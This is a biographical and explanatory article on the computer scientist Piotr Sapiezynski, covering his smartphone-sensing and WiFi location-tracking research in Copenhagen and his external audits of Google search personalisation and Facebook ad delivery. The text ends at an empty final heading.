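# Piotr Sapiezynski: career and research, from smartphone data to algorithm audits

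## Education, posts and collaborators

Piotr Sapiezynski (in Polish, Sapieżyński) is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. He studies how online platforms select what each user sees, such as ads on Facebook and videos on TikTok. Working from outside the companies, without access to their code, he infers how a system behaves by giving it carefully chosen inputs and comparing the results. Earlier, in Denmark, he studied what a stranger can learn about a smartphone's owner from the data the phone collects.

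Sapiezynski is an assistant research professor in Northeastern's Khoury College of Computer Sciences, the title given on the college's staff page, Northeastern University's *Piotr Sapiezynski*. Alan Mislove, the Northeastern professor he has published with most often, still calls him a research scientist on a personal website, and Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) calls him a professor.

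### Degrees and posts

Sapiezynski earned a bachelor's degree in radiocommunication and multimedia at the Warsaw University of Technology. He then moved to the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), where he earned a master's in digital media engineering and a doctorate in network science, the study of the overall structure of connections in a population, such as which people meet or which phones call each other.

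His doctoral project ran from 1 May 2013 to 22 June 2016, according to the Technical University of Denmark's records. The university published his 203-page thesis, *From Raw Data to Social Systems*, in 2017. It is about telling signal from noise in the data that phone sensors record, and much of his later work could be described in the same way, with other kinds of data. During his doctorate he was on the team of the Copenhagen Networks Study, a large project on how people meet and communicate, which Stopczynski, Sekara and colleagues described in *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* (2014).

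According to Mislove's CV, he joined Mislove's group at Northeastern as a postdoctoral researcher in April 2017 and became a research scientist in August 2019. He was an associate research scientist in October 2022 (Northeastern Global News, 2022), so his professorial title is more recent. He had been publishing with people in Boston for four years when he moved there.

### The 2013 study of Google search

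The first joint paper came out at the World Wide Web conference in Rio de Janeiro in May 2013, about two weeks after the official start of Sapiezynski's doctorate. The experiments behind it date from the autumn of 2012. He was the only one of the seven authors at a European university. Five were at Northeastern and one was at AT&T's research labs.

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues studied how much Google's search results vary from person to person, and which facts about a person cause the variation. Google had personalised results for everyone, with or without an account, since 2009, but had published little about how it did so. The writer Eli Pariser had warned of a "filter bubble", in which people see only what an algorithm expects them to want. In one of his examples, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian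 revolution got news of the protests, while others got travel agencies. Hardly anyone had tried to measure the effect.

Comparing two people's results for the same search is not enough to measure personalisation, because identical searches often return different results for reasons unrelated to who is searching. Google updates its index constantly, and its data centres can return different results at the same moment. It also runs experiments on its users, altering some results to see who clicks. An earlier search can also affect the next one. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters brought up a page about whether the chain had a shop in Hawaii. Hannak and colleagues found that this last effect disappeared after ten minutes.

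To remove what noise it could, the team had every account in an experiment send the same query at the same moment, to the same Google server address and normally from neighbouring internet addresses, then wait eleven minutes before the next one. Nine of 22 machines that the team rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia got British results, probably because a location database listed them in the wrong country, and the team kept Amazon's machines out of the published experiments.

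Outsiders can't control some noise, such as Google's own experiments, so the researchers measured it. In each experiment, two of the accounts had the same profile and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. The researchers counted a difference between other accounts as personalisation only if it was larger than this noise.

To find out how much personalisation ordinary people get, the team needed ordinary people. They recruited 200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them two dollars to run 80 searches while logged in to their own Google accounts. The searches went through a relay computer that the researchers controlled. Each time a worker searched, the relay had two nearly blank accounts run the same query in parallel. That gives three lists of results for every search, and the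 measure is a subtraction:

personalisation = (how often the worker's results differ from a blank account's) − (how often the two blank accounts' results differ from each other)

On average, 11.7% of first-page results differed because of personalisation. Results near the top of the page varied less than those near the bottom. Searches for companies and politics ("home depot", "greece", "human rights") showed the most personalisation, and factual and medical ones ("what is gout") the least. The true figure for 2012 was probably higher. The workers' searches went through a relay, and Google rejected encrypted searches sent that way, so the workers had to send theirs unencrypted. Google switched off some kinds of personalisation for unencrypted searches.

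Real people are much less useful for finding out which facts matter, because they differ in too many ways at once. For the second question, the team therefore created Google accounts that were identical except for one feature, and ran a standard list of 120 searches from each account every day for a week. They varied the browser, the operating system, the age and gender on the profile, the location of the computer, and whether the user was logged in. They also built a history for some accounts by searching, clicking or browsing as members of a particular group might. For example, they used one account to visit websites popular with people who earn more than $150,000 a year.

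Location changed both which results appeared and their order. Turning one state's list into another's took about two edits on average, such as insertions, deletions or swaps. Logging in changed only the order. None of the other factors (age, gender, browser, operating system and the three kinds of history) had an effect above the noise.

The finding on history surprised Hannak and colleagues, and it should be treated with some caution. They suggested that a user's history may affect results only for a short time, as in the "hawaii" example, and planned longer experiments to confirm the finding. A few days of scripted browsing is also far less history than Google held on the 200 real users. In the first experiment, all 200 workers reached Google from the relay's single internet address, yet they still got results tied to different places, such as different branches of the same shop, so Google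 evidently had some other way of locating them. The study is most safely read as a fair lower limit on how much personalisation there was in 2012, and a less complete account of where it came from.

### Audits, test accounts and ads

A study like this is usually called an algorithm audit. Researchers test an automated system from outside by controlling its inputs and comparing its outputs. In Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs*, Sapiezynski said such audits aim to understand how platforms work, but also "how they fail, when they fail, how they harm individuals and societies". The group's homepage, Northeastern University's *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*, lists the Google study first, followed by projects on Uber's surge pricing, Amazon's marketplace and the search engines that recruiters use to find résumés.

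An audit can show that changing one input changes the output, but it cannot reveal the code, let alone what the engineers intended. If it finds no effect, that result covers only the inputs the researchers tried. These limits apply to all of Sapiezynski's audit work, which is why his papers describe their set-up at such length.

A test account, or sock puppet, is an account that researchers run to see how a platform responds to predetermined behaviour. The invented Google users of 2012 were test accounts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues including Sapiezynski, uses test accounts on TikTok.

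Ad targeting is the advertiser's choice of which users may see an ad, such as women over thirty in Ohio. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which of those users see it. The platform has to choose because an advertiser's budget seldom covers everyone in the target group. Delivery is skewed when an ad reaches one group more than another in a way the advertiser did not ask for.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a study of a US state government's ads on Google, lists three main causes of skewed ad delivery. The platform predicts who will find an ad relevant, and those predictions can differ by race or gender. Some groups cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them. Groups also differ in how often they respond to ads. A company with no prejudice can therefore aim a job ad at both men and women and still have it seen mostly by men.

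Advertisers control targeting and platforms control delivery, so the distinction also affects who is responsible for the outcome. Research on discrimination in online ads had focused mainly on targeting until *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) examined delivery on Facebook.

### Collaborators

Sapiezynski rarely publishes alone, and his collaborations explain much of how he went from studying phone data to studying advertising.

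Mislove is the link between the two periods. He came to Northeastern in 2009 with a doctorate from Rice University on online social networks, and he had been publishing with Sune Lehmann, a DTU researcher on the Copenhagen Networks Study, since 2011. That may be how Sapiezynski, then in Denmark, came to work on a Boston project about Google. Mislove later spent the 2015–16 academic year as a guest professor of economics at Copenhagen University, and in October 2015 he, Lehmann, Sapiezynski and R. Gatej published a paper on mapping WiFi routers.

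Mislove mainly brought a group already set up to audit platforms, and some experience of the relevant law and government. He has testified before Congress on algorithmic fairness. He was also a plaintiff in an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit that, by his account, successfully challenged the use of the main US anti-hacking law against online research into discrimination. The case matters to anyone who runs test accounts, because platforms commonly forbid false profiles. For most of 2023 and 2024 he was Deputy US Chief Technology Officer for Privacy at the White House. He is now a professor and the senior associate dean for academic affairs at Khoury.

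Christo Wilson joined Northeastern in 2012, straight after his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and in time for the Google experiments. Much of his work concerns systems that rank things or people, such as search engines and online marketplaces. Two of the papers he wrote with Sapiezynski and Mislove are about fairness. The first, from 2017 and also written with Lehmann, is about predicting students' academic performance where one gender is heavily outnumbered. The second, from 2019, is about how fairly a ranked list represents different groups, taking into account where on the list people look. Wilson is now a professor and an associate dean at Khoury. He and his colleagues are building the National Internet Observatory, which will collect data on the online habits of a large panel of US residents for other researchers to use.

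Muhammad Ali started a doctorate in Boston under Mislove and Wilson in August 2018, just after finishing a master's thesis at Saarland University in Germany on bias in the attributes that Facebook offers for ad targeting. He and Sapiezynski share first authorship of the 2019 Facebook paper and of a 2021 paper on political ads. Ali finished the doctorate in October 2023 with a thesis on the harms of personalised advertising, stayed for a time as a postdoctoral researcher working on the safety of language models, and now works at Amazon.

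Two co-authors of both those papers came from outside the university. Aleksandra Korolova, a specialist in privacy and fairness, had worked as a research scientist at Google and a privacy adviser at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. She taught at the University of Southern California before moving to Princeton in 2022, according to Princeton University's *Aleksandra Korolova (on leave)*. She is an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs there and continues to design her own audits. She also sits on a United Nations panel on AI, according to Princeton University's *Two Computer Scientists Named to U.N. Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2026, Princeton SPIA's *SPIAccolades* (2026) announced her election to the council of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence.

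Aaron Rieke, who handled the policy side, was managing director of Upturn, a Washington group that works on technology and civil rights, from 2017 to 2022. He then moved to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, where Commissioner Bedoya appointed him chief of staff and attorney-advisor. Upturn's profile, *Aaron Rieke*, still lists him in the FTC job, but it is out of date. Bedoya resigned in June 2025, three months after President Trump fired him, according to Privacy Daily's *Ex-FTC Commissioner Bedoya Joins Antitrust Organization* (2025).

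The most recent of these partnerships is with Levi Kaplan, a doctoral student whom Sapiezynski and Mislove co-advise. Kaplan took up research on fairness in technology as a Northeastern undergraduate, began the doctorate in 2022 and now mainly audits TikTok's feed, according to Northeastern University's *Levi Kaplan*. He is first author of the 2026 TikTok paper, and Nicole Gerzon, another of Mislove's doctoral students, is a co-author.

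### Main publications

The bibliography *Piotr Sapiezynski* lists at least 32 papers by him from 2013 to 2024, but it counts preprints and published versions of the same work separately. The table includes the main ones and the TikTok paper, which appeared in May 2026.

| Year | Title | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Measuring Personalization of Web Search | World Wide Web Conference (WWW) |
| 2014 | Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution | PLOS ONE |
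| 2015 | Opportunities and Challenges in Crowdsourced Wardriving | ACM Internet Measurement Conference (IMC) |
| 2017 | Inferring Person-to-Person Proximity Using WiFi Signals | Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies |
| 2019 | Discrimination through Optimization | Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction |
| 2021 | Ad Delivery Algorithms: The Hidden Arbiters of Political Messaging | ACM Conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM) |
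| 2022 | Algorithms that "Don't See Color": Measuring Biases in Lookalike and Special Ad Audiences | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) |
| 2022 | Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization | ACM Internet Measurement Conference (IMC) |
| 2023 | Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook | USENIX Security Symposium |
| 2024 | On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting | Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction |
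| 2026 | When 'For You' Isn't for You: Measuring User Agency in TikTok's Algorithmic Feed | International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM) |

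## Phone data and privacy research

The 2014, 2015 and 2017 papers in the table above draw on the Copenhagen Networks Study. The study used social sensing, which means recording how people move and meet through phones or other devices. Researchers at DTU gave smartphones to about 1,000 of the university's students. They logged where the phones went, which other phones came near them, and whom the students called, texted and interacted with on Facebook. They also used questionnaires to ask the students about personality, health and politics.

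Phone companies' call records cover millions of people, but they can miss friendships between people who meet every day and never call each other. Stopczynski and colleagues therefore wanted many kinds of data about the same people. Most of the comparable studies they listed had fewer than 200 participants.

The study began in 2012 with more than 130 students, and the larger round followed in 2013. Data collection in that round ran until February 2016 and involved 851 students, according to *Multi-scale spatio-temporal analysis of human mobility* (2016). Students agreed to use the free phone as their main one, and they could inspect and delete their data on a website.

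Arkadiusz Stopczynski is the first author of the paper that introduced the study, and Sapiezynski is the third of seven. Sune Lehmann is listed last, where the senior researcher's name usually goes, on both that paper and the three WiFi papers described below. Sapiezynski's contribution is clearest in the WiFi papers, which he led. He also supplied improved location traces to at least one outside researcher.

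### Tracking people by WiFi

A phone regularly scans for WiFi networks, even when its owner isn't trying to connect. Each router broadcasts a unique identifier, and the phone records a list of the identifiers in range, without coordinates. In *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals* (2015), Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues showed that such lists can be turned into a record of someone's movements with little extra information.

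The method relies on routers mostly staying where they are. If a phone picks up a router within one second of a GPS fix, the researchers treat the router as "known" and assign it the GPS position. Any phone that later picks up the same router must be near that spot, usually within tens of metres, so it can be located without GPS.

The data came from the study's first round and covered 200 days, from October 2012 to April 2013. The team included 63 participants whose phones had delivered at least half of the expected readings. The phones typically scanned for WiFi every 16 seconds, while GPS fixes came minutes apart.

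To measure how well the method worked, the researchers divided each day into 144 bins of ten minutes and calculated what they called time coverage:

time coverage = (bins with at least one known router) ÷ (bins with any WiFi data)

If a phone has WiFi data for 100 of the day's 144 bins, and a known router appears in 80 of those, coverage is 80%. The other 44 bins don't count, so time when the phone was switched off doesn't lower the figure. The results therefore describe recorded time rather than a person's whole day.

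The team next discarded most of the GPS data to see how much it needed. With less than 1% of the available fixes, about one per person per day at random times, known routers covered 80% of participants' time. The 80% assumes that participants pool the router locations they find, as users of a service like Google Maps in effect do. When each person could use only their own data, coverage was 70%.

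Someone who holds only the WiFi lists can do even better by looking routers up in a commercial database. The median participant's phone picked up 22,000 routers during the study, but knowing the positions of about 20 per person was enough to locate them 90% of the time, provided the database had those positions right. For a few people, four were enough. One author tried the method on his own phone, which recorded 3,822 routers in 48 hours. Eight of them covered 95% of the time, and the one that appeared every night was clearly in his home.

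Location data also stayed useful for a long time. Routers that the students located in the first week covered about 55% of their time until Christmas. After that, coverage fell for students who relied on their own data, because some had changed their routines. Coverage from the pooled data did not fall, since students mostly moved on to places other participants already visited.

With pooled data, a student in a dormitory could refuse to share any location data and still be easy to find, because the neighbours had shared theirs. For a fifth of participants, routers that other people had located in the first week covered more than 80% of their time throughout the study.

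Sapiezynski and colleagues concluded that everyone should treat WiFi records strictly as location data. Android, which then ran on 85% of new smartphones, did not treat them that way. It required separate permissions for location and WiFi information, and did not class the WiFi permission as "dangerous". Popular apps including Candy Crush Saga and Angry Birds requested WiFi information without asking for location. The researchers said these apps could track their users, but did not claim that any did. An app that had location access for a week and then lost it could still track its user for months.

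The sample is the main weakness. Students at one university share lecture halls and dormitories, which makes pooled data look more useful than it would be among strangers. The 70% figure is a better guide to the general population because it doesn't depend on other people's data. The authors expected their results to generalise, and thought that people with one fixed workplace might need fewer routers than students who move around a campus. That is plausible, but data from 63 students isn't enough to establish it.

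### Mapping routers and detecting meetings

Some routers move, which is a problem for a method that depends on their staying in place. Sapiezynski, Gatej, Mislove and Lehmann measured how serious the problem was in *Opportunities and Challenges in Crowdsourced Wardriving* (2015). ("Wardriving" originally meant driving around a city to record its WiFi networks.) Using 18 months of data from more than 800 of the study's phones, they examined the 376,000 routers that phones had detected at least five times together with a GPS fix.

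About 70% of these routers were stationary, meaning that at least 95% of sightings fell within 300 metres of a central point. Nearly all the rest were mobile, such as routers on buses and phones acting as hotspots. To check the method, the researchers looked at 650 routers with the network names of Copenhagen's buses and trains, and found that it had correctly classed 642 as mobile. With only five sightings per router, however, it misclassified about 18%. Position estimates from two sightings were off by 50 metres on average, so the tracking paper's rule that one sighting is enough must have placed many routers only roughly.

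Stationary routers made up less than 4% of the 7.2 million routers that the phones had detected, but they were enough to locate phones in 73% of all scans, with a median error of 15 metres. The results were slightly better than those from Google's location service, although the students' identical phones may have made the task easier. Google and Apple had built databases like this for years but published little about them. This one covered greater Copenhagen, took up 9 megabytes, and was a by-product of a study of a few hundred students that had a different purpose.

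The next method did without a map altogether. Two phones in the same room pick up much the same routers, wherever the room happens to be. Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Person-to-person Proximity Using WiFi Signals*, used this to work out who was near whom among about 800 students over a year. They checked the answers against Bluetooth, which the phones used to detect each other at up to about ten metres. The best single clue was the overlap between the two lists:

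similarity = (routers on both lists) ÷ (routers on either list)

If two phones each list ten routers and have eight in common, they list 12 different routers in total, so the similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67. Dividing by the total helps because crowded places tend to have many routers, and most people in a crowd are not there together.

The researchers added other clues, such as signal strength, trained a machine-learning model on half a million pairs of scans, and tested it on more than 110 million others. Given one pair of phones within Bluetooth range and one pair outside it, the model ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 84% using similarity alone and 50% for guessing. The test was fairly demanding, because even the pairs outside Bluetooth range had at least one router in common.

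Bluetooth sensing requires phones to stay discoverable, which lets strangers track them or try to connect. WiFi sensing avoids that privacy risk but creates another, because an app with access to WiFi lists could work out whom its users meet. By 2017 Android had started to require location permission for WiFi scans, but most phones then in use would never get the update. The study also had practical limits. All the phones were the same model, about 5% of scans found no network, and the researchers could not verify actual distances.

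*Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* (Alessandretti, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2016) helps to explain why a handful of routers can reveal so much. The researchers analysed the movements of about 40,000 people in four datasets, including the Copenhagen one. They counted a place as familiar if a person had visited it at least twice in the previous 20 weeks and spent more than ten minutes a week there on average. People kept discovering new places but dropped old ones at about the same rate, so the number of familiar places stayed at around 25.

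Lack of time does not fully explain the limit. When the researchers shuffled whole days from different parts of the record, keeping each day's schedule intact, the number of familiar places went up. People with more familiar places also tended to have more social contacts. Most of the 40,000 people were Sony app users rather than students, so the sample is broader than those in the WiFi papers.

### Contact-tracing apps

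In the spring of 2020, governments began to use Bluetooth much as the Copenhagen study had, to record which phones had been close to each other. Contact-tracing apps used these records to alert people if someone they had met tested positive for COVID-19. Sapiezynski, who had worked with this kind of data for years, was sceptical of the apps. He wrote *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (Sapiezynski, Pruessing and Sekara, 2020) with a human rights specialist and another researcher from the Copenhagen study.

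The first problem was that fewer than half the world's people had a smartphone, and only about three-quarters of those phones supported the right kind of Bluetooth, so only roughly a third of people had a suitable phone. Older people were most at risk from the virus and least likely to have one. In the United States, 53% of people aged 65 and over had a smartphone, compared with 96% of those under 30.

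The second problem was Bluetooth itself. A human body weakens the signal, while walls often let it through, so a phone in a back pocket may seem far away and a neighbour may seem to be in the room. Some years earlier, the researchers had put identical phones in an empty room and found it very hard to tell a distance of one metre from three, an important difference for COVID-19.

Sapiezynski and colleagues also explained why they used Bluetooth in their own research. They wrote that it was the best measure available and that academics mostly used it to simulate how fast a disease might spread through a population. Errors matter less in these simulations than in an app that advises a particular person to stay at home.

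Few people were installing the apps. After six weeks, fewer than one in five residents of Singapore had the national app. Both people in an encounter need it, so if users are spread evenly, that level of adoption covers fewer than one encounter in 25. By mid-May 2020, only Israel and the Czech Republic might have reached the 60% often cited as the minimum, and only on the most optimistic estimate. These figures were early, and some came from apps only a few weeks old. The authors' last objection, which would have held at any level of adoption, was that a warning is of little use to someone who can't get a test or afford to stay at home.

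They did not oppose contact tracing and wanted governments to hire more human tracers. They worried more that governments would keep the apps' surveillance powers after the pandemic, as the United States had kept the Patriot Act after the attacks of 2001.

### Facebook's use of contact details

Sapiezynski's interest in privacy seems to have grown out of the phone research. Lehmann later interviewed him for the podcast *Too Lazy to Read the Paper*. According to the show notes, the work made him "closely aware of and alert to the privacy risks" of accumulating personal data. At Northeastern, he began to examine a company that had collected a large amount of personal data.

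Facebook lets advertisers build a Custom Audience from tracking on other websites or from a list of phone numbers or email addresses. When an advertiser uploads a list, Facebook matches it to accounts and shows those users the ads. *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising* (Venkatadri, Lucherini, Sapiezynski and Mislove, 2019) examined where Facebook got the contact details it matched against. PII stands for personally identifiable information.

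Facebook did not tell advertisers which people on a list it had matched. It gave them only a deliberately imprecise estimate of how many active users the list would reach. The researchers found through experiments in early 2018 that Facebook rounded the true number in steps of two, added or subtracted a random amount, and rounded the result to a multiple of ten.

The random noise depended on the records in the list, so uploading the same list again gave the same answer. The team got around this by padding lists with fake records, such as Italian phone numbers far too long to exist. Each new set of fakes changed the noise without changing the number of real users. The researchers overcame the noise by taking 1,225 readings per list.

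They then looked for a list at a rounding threshold, where one more real user would change the results. If adding a phone number changed the results, the number belonged to an active Facebook user. In a trial, the technique gave the right answer for all ten fake records and all five real ones.

With this tool they could test one source of contact details at a time. They bought a new SIM card, checked that its number did not already match anyone, and gave the number to Facebook in only one way, through one of their own accounts. They then checked daily, for up to a month, whether the number had begun to match. If it had, they targeted an ad at the number to see whether the ad reached the right account.

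| How Facebook could get the details | Could advertisers use them? |
|---|---|
| User adds them to a profile and confirms them | Yes, within 6 days |
| User gives a number to Facebook Messenger | Yes, after 9 days |
| User asks for alerts about unfamiliar logins | Yes, after 17 days |
| User sets up two-factor authentication, a second check at login | Yes, after 22 days |
| A friend uploads an address book | Yes, after about a month |
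| User gives a number to WhatsApp | No |
| An advertiser uploads them in a customer list | No |

Venkatadri and colleagues ran every test except the baseline, which used profile details, with the account's privacy settings at their strictest. They found no setting that let users see or control which contact details advertisers could use. Some of the phone numbers did not appear in the data users downloaded from Facebook.

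The study used only three people's accounts, but that matters little for the positive results, because a single ad targeted through a phone number given only for security proves that Facebook allows such targeting. The negative results are weaker, and the researchers acknowledged that Facebook might use WhatsApp numbers in situations they had not tried.

Facebook could learn a phone number that a user had deliberately withheld if a friend uploaded an address book containing it, much as neighbours' data had revealed information about the dormitory students in Copenhagen. For Gizmodo's *Facebook Is Giving Advertisers Access to Your Shadow Contact Information*, a reporter aimed an ad at Mislove's office landline, a number he had never given to Facebook. Mislove saw the ad within hours. A year earlier, Facebook's press office had denied using such information for ads. Now a spokesperson said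 that someone else had probably uploaded the number, and the company's position on such uploads was that "people own their address books". Facebook did not dispute any of the findings, and pointed out that users could now set up two-factor authentication without a phone number.

The research may also have contributed to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC. *Facebook ad algorithms may be harmful to well-informed democratic society*, an article from Sapiezynski's employer, Northeastern University, says the team's findings about Facebook's collection and use of personal data without consent "became a part of" the settlement. The article does not name the study, though this one is the obvious candidate. It also does not explain whether the FTC relied on the research or raised the same practices independently, so it does not by itself establish that the study influenced the case.

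## The audit of Facebook's job and housing ads

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of breaking the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics. HUD alleged, among other things, that Facebook's own ad delivery was discriminatory. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" of this. On 3 April, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues published a paper that provided evidence of discriminatory ad delivery.

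In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, bought housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook promised to catch such ads, but a year later ProPublica could still exclude African Americans from housing ads. Ali and colleagues wanted to know what happens when an advertiser excludes nobody.

### How the ad auction works

An advertiser gives Facebook an ad, a target audience, a budget and an objective, such as getting people to click. Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest "total value" wins. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, give the formula as:

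total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

Most advertisers set only a budget, and Facebook decides how much to bid for each user. The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants. Ad quality is a score that penalises things like clickbait.

Suppose a timber company and a cosmetics company each bid $1 for a click, and their ads are of equal quality. If Facebook predicts that a man has a 3% chance of clicking the timber ad and a 1% chance of clicking the cosmetics ad, the bids are worth three cents and one cent. The timber ad wins, and the cosmetics company would have to bid more than $3 to beat it.

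Price can skew delivery too, because an ad with a small budget tends to lose the auctions for people whom many advertisers want.

### Budgets and pictures

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of price first. Lambrecht and colleagues had found that ads for science and technology education reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click on ads. Lambrecht's team suspected that women were more expensive to reach. To check, Ali and colleagues ran one ad at six daily budgets, from $1 to $50, and changed nothing else. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. In later experiments, the team gave the ads it compared equal budgets.

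The researchers next ran two ads with obvious gender stereotypes, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, and made both open to all adults in the United States. Men made up more than 75% of the bodybuilding ad's viewers, and women made up more than 90% of the cosmetics ad's. When the researchers stripped both ads down to a link and a blank picture, the gap nearly closed, with men making up 48% of viewers for bodybuilding and 40% for cosmetics. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the picture brought back the skew.

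The skew was there from the start, which suggests that Facebook had not simply learned from early clicks which users liked which ad. When the team swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender split reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

A more direct experiment tested whether an ad's picture affected who was shown the ad even when people couldn't see the picture. The researchers took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made copies with every pixel set to 98% transparent. Users saw a blank white square, but the file still contained the picture. When the team targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for the "feminine" ones, whether or not people could see them. In a smaller audience, built from random phone numbers, the gap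 was only about four percentage points, but it was still statistically significant.

People can't respond to a picture they can't see, so the result strongly suggests that Facebook's software classified the images and used the classification to choose the audience, though it doesn't show how the classifier worked.

### Measuring race

Facebook tells advertisers the age, gender and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race, so the team used location to infer it. North Carolina's public voter records include race, which let the researchers build a Custom Audience with about 900,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and almost as many Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. Someone who saw the ad in Raleigh was therefore presumably one of the white voters on the list, and someone who saw it in Charlotte was presumably one of the Black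 voters.

About 10% of the ads went to people outside these areas, whose race the team could not infer. The first version of the paper wrongly put this figure at 40–50%. At Facebook's request, the team also relabelled the share of white users in its charts as "estimated".

With this method, a difference between regions can look like a difference between races. For example, people around Charlotte might be more interested in cheap houses, whatever their race. To account for this, the researchers ran each housing ad twice, the second time with white voters from the Charlotte group of areas and Black voters from the Raleigh group. They did not do this for the job ads, so regional differences could explain some of the racial skew reported for those. The gender figures came directly from Facebook and don't have this problem.

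### The job and housing ads

As a trial, the team advertised lists of the year's best albums. The audience was 80% white for the country music list and 13% white for the hip-hop list. Facebook uses the same system to deliver job ads, although most people would probably say it worked as intended for the music ads.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job and linked each ad to real vacancies. Each job had five versions of its ad. Four showed people of different race and gender, and one showed nobody. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same budget and target audience. They therefore faced the same competition from other advertisers, so price could not explain the differences between them.

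Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% women. Black users made up 75% of the audience for taxi jobs and more than 75% for janitor jobs. Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

The housing ads varied in whether the home was for rent or for sale, and in whether it was cheap or luxurious. The gender mix of the audience varied little between ads, but the share of Black users ranged from about 51% for cheap houses to buy to over 72% for luxury rentals. A plain ad for Google, run alongside as a baseline, had an audience similar to that of the luxury rentals, perhaps because Black voters on the list were easier to match to Facebook accounts or used Facebook more. The evidence of skew is therefore the gap between ads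 with the same target audience rather than the 72% itself, and the ad for cheap houses was the unusual one.

### Limits and Facebook's response

The researchers wrote all the ads in the study and spent a little over $8,500 running them. The results don't show how Facebook delivers lumber ads in general, let alone all job ads. Some evidence comes from real employers. ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* (2019) describes a recruitment ad for drivers by a company called Dolese, which had no preference for men. More than 20,000 people saw the ad and 87% of them were men, but a single ad with no comparison can't show why.

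Ali and colleagues did not claim that every skew was wrong or discriminatory, but they called the results for jobs and housing "potentially discriminatory in a legal sense". Sapiezynski later told Northeastern University that he was willing to believe the system worked well for selling products. With opportunities such as jobs, he said, Facebook was "basically replicating the biases that we already know exist".

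The 2019 study didn't address a possible defense of skewed job ads, that one group is more likely to be qualified. A later study did, as Basileal Imana, a computer scientist now at Princeton, explained in an interview with the Siegel Family Endowment. His team advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more are women. The jobs require similar qualifications, but Facebook still showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men and the Instacart ad to a larger share of women.

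In a separate lawsuit, Facebook had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". This mattered because a US law known as Section 230 gives platforms broad immunity for content that other people publish. Ali and colleagues called the claim misleading, since Facebook itself chooses who sees an ad. They left it to the courts to decide whether the company could lose its immunity because of that choice.

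They also warned that restricting targeting would not fix delivery and could increase its effects, because advertisers with fewer targeting options choose broader audiences and leave more of the selection to Facebook. Their suggested remedies included showing some ads to a random sample of the target audience and requiring the delivery algorithm to meet a fairness standard.

### Removing gender from the inputs

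Facebook had already agreed in March 2019 to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, as part of a settlement of lawsuits by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups. For these ads, it also replaced Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list, such as existing customers. The replacement, Special Ad Audiences, worked in the same way but ignored age, gender, religious views, ZIP code and several other details.

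In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the new tool produced less biased audiences. They gave both tools the same lists of voters, each with a known share of men. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. The results for age were similar.

The evidence on race is weaker. The team compared the audiences with large samples of North Carolina voters. Starting from a list of Black voters, the new tool selected about 62% of the Black sample and 12% of the white one. But most people in the audiences were not in the voter records, and the team called this result suggestive rather than conclusive.

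Two ProPublica journalists proposed a more realistic test, in which the researchers played the part of an employer, Facebook, looking for people similar to its current staff. The team generated every possible company email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, more than 12 million in all, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When the team aimed a job ad at the resulting Special Ad Audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%.

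The tool did not use gender as an input, but it used many characteristics correlated with gender, which in combination served almost as well. Sapiezynski and colleagues faulted the idea that removing a characteristic from an algorithm's inputs removes it from the results. They did not accuse Facebook of building the tool badly or breaking the settlement. HUD had recently proposed a rule based on a similar idea, which would have given companies a defence if their algorithms did not rely on protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. The researchers said their results showed that this approach was flawed.

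### The people in the picture

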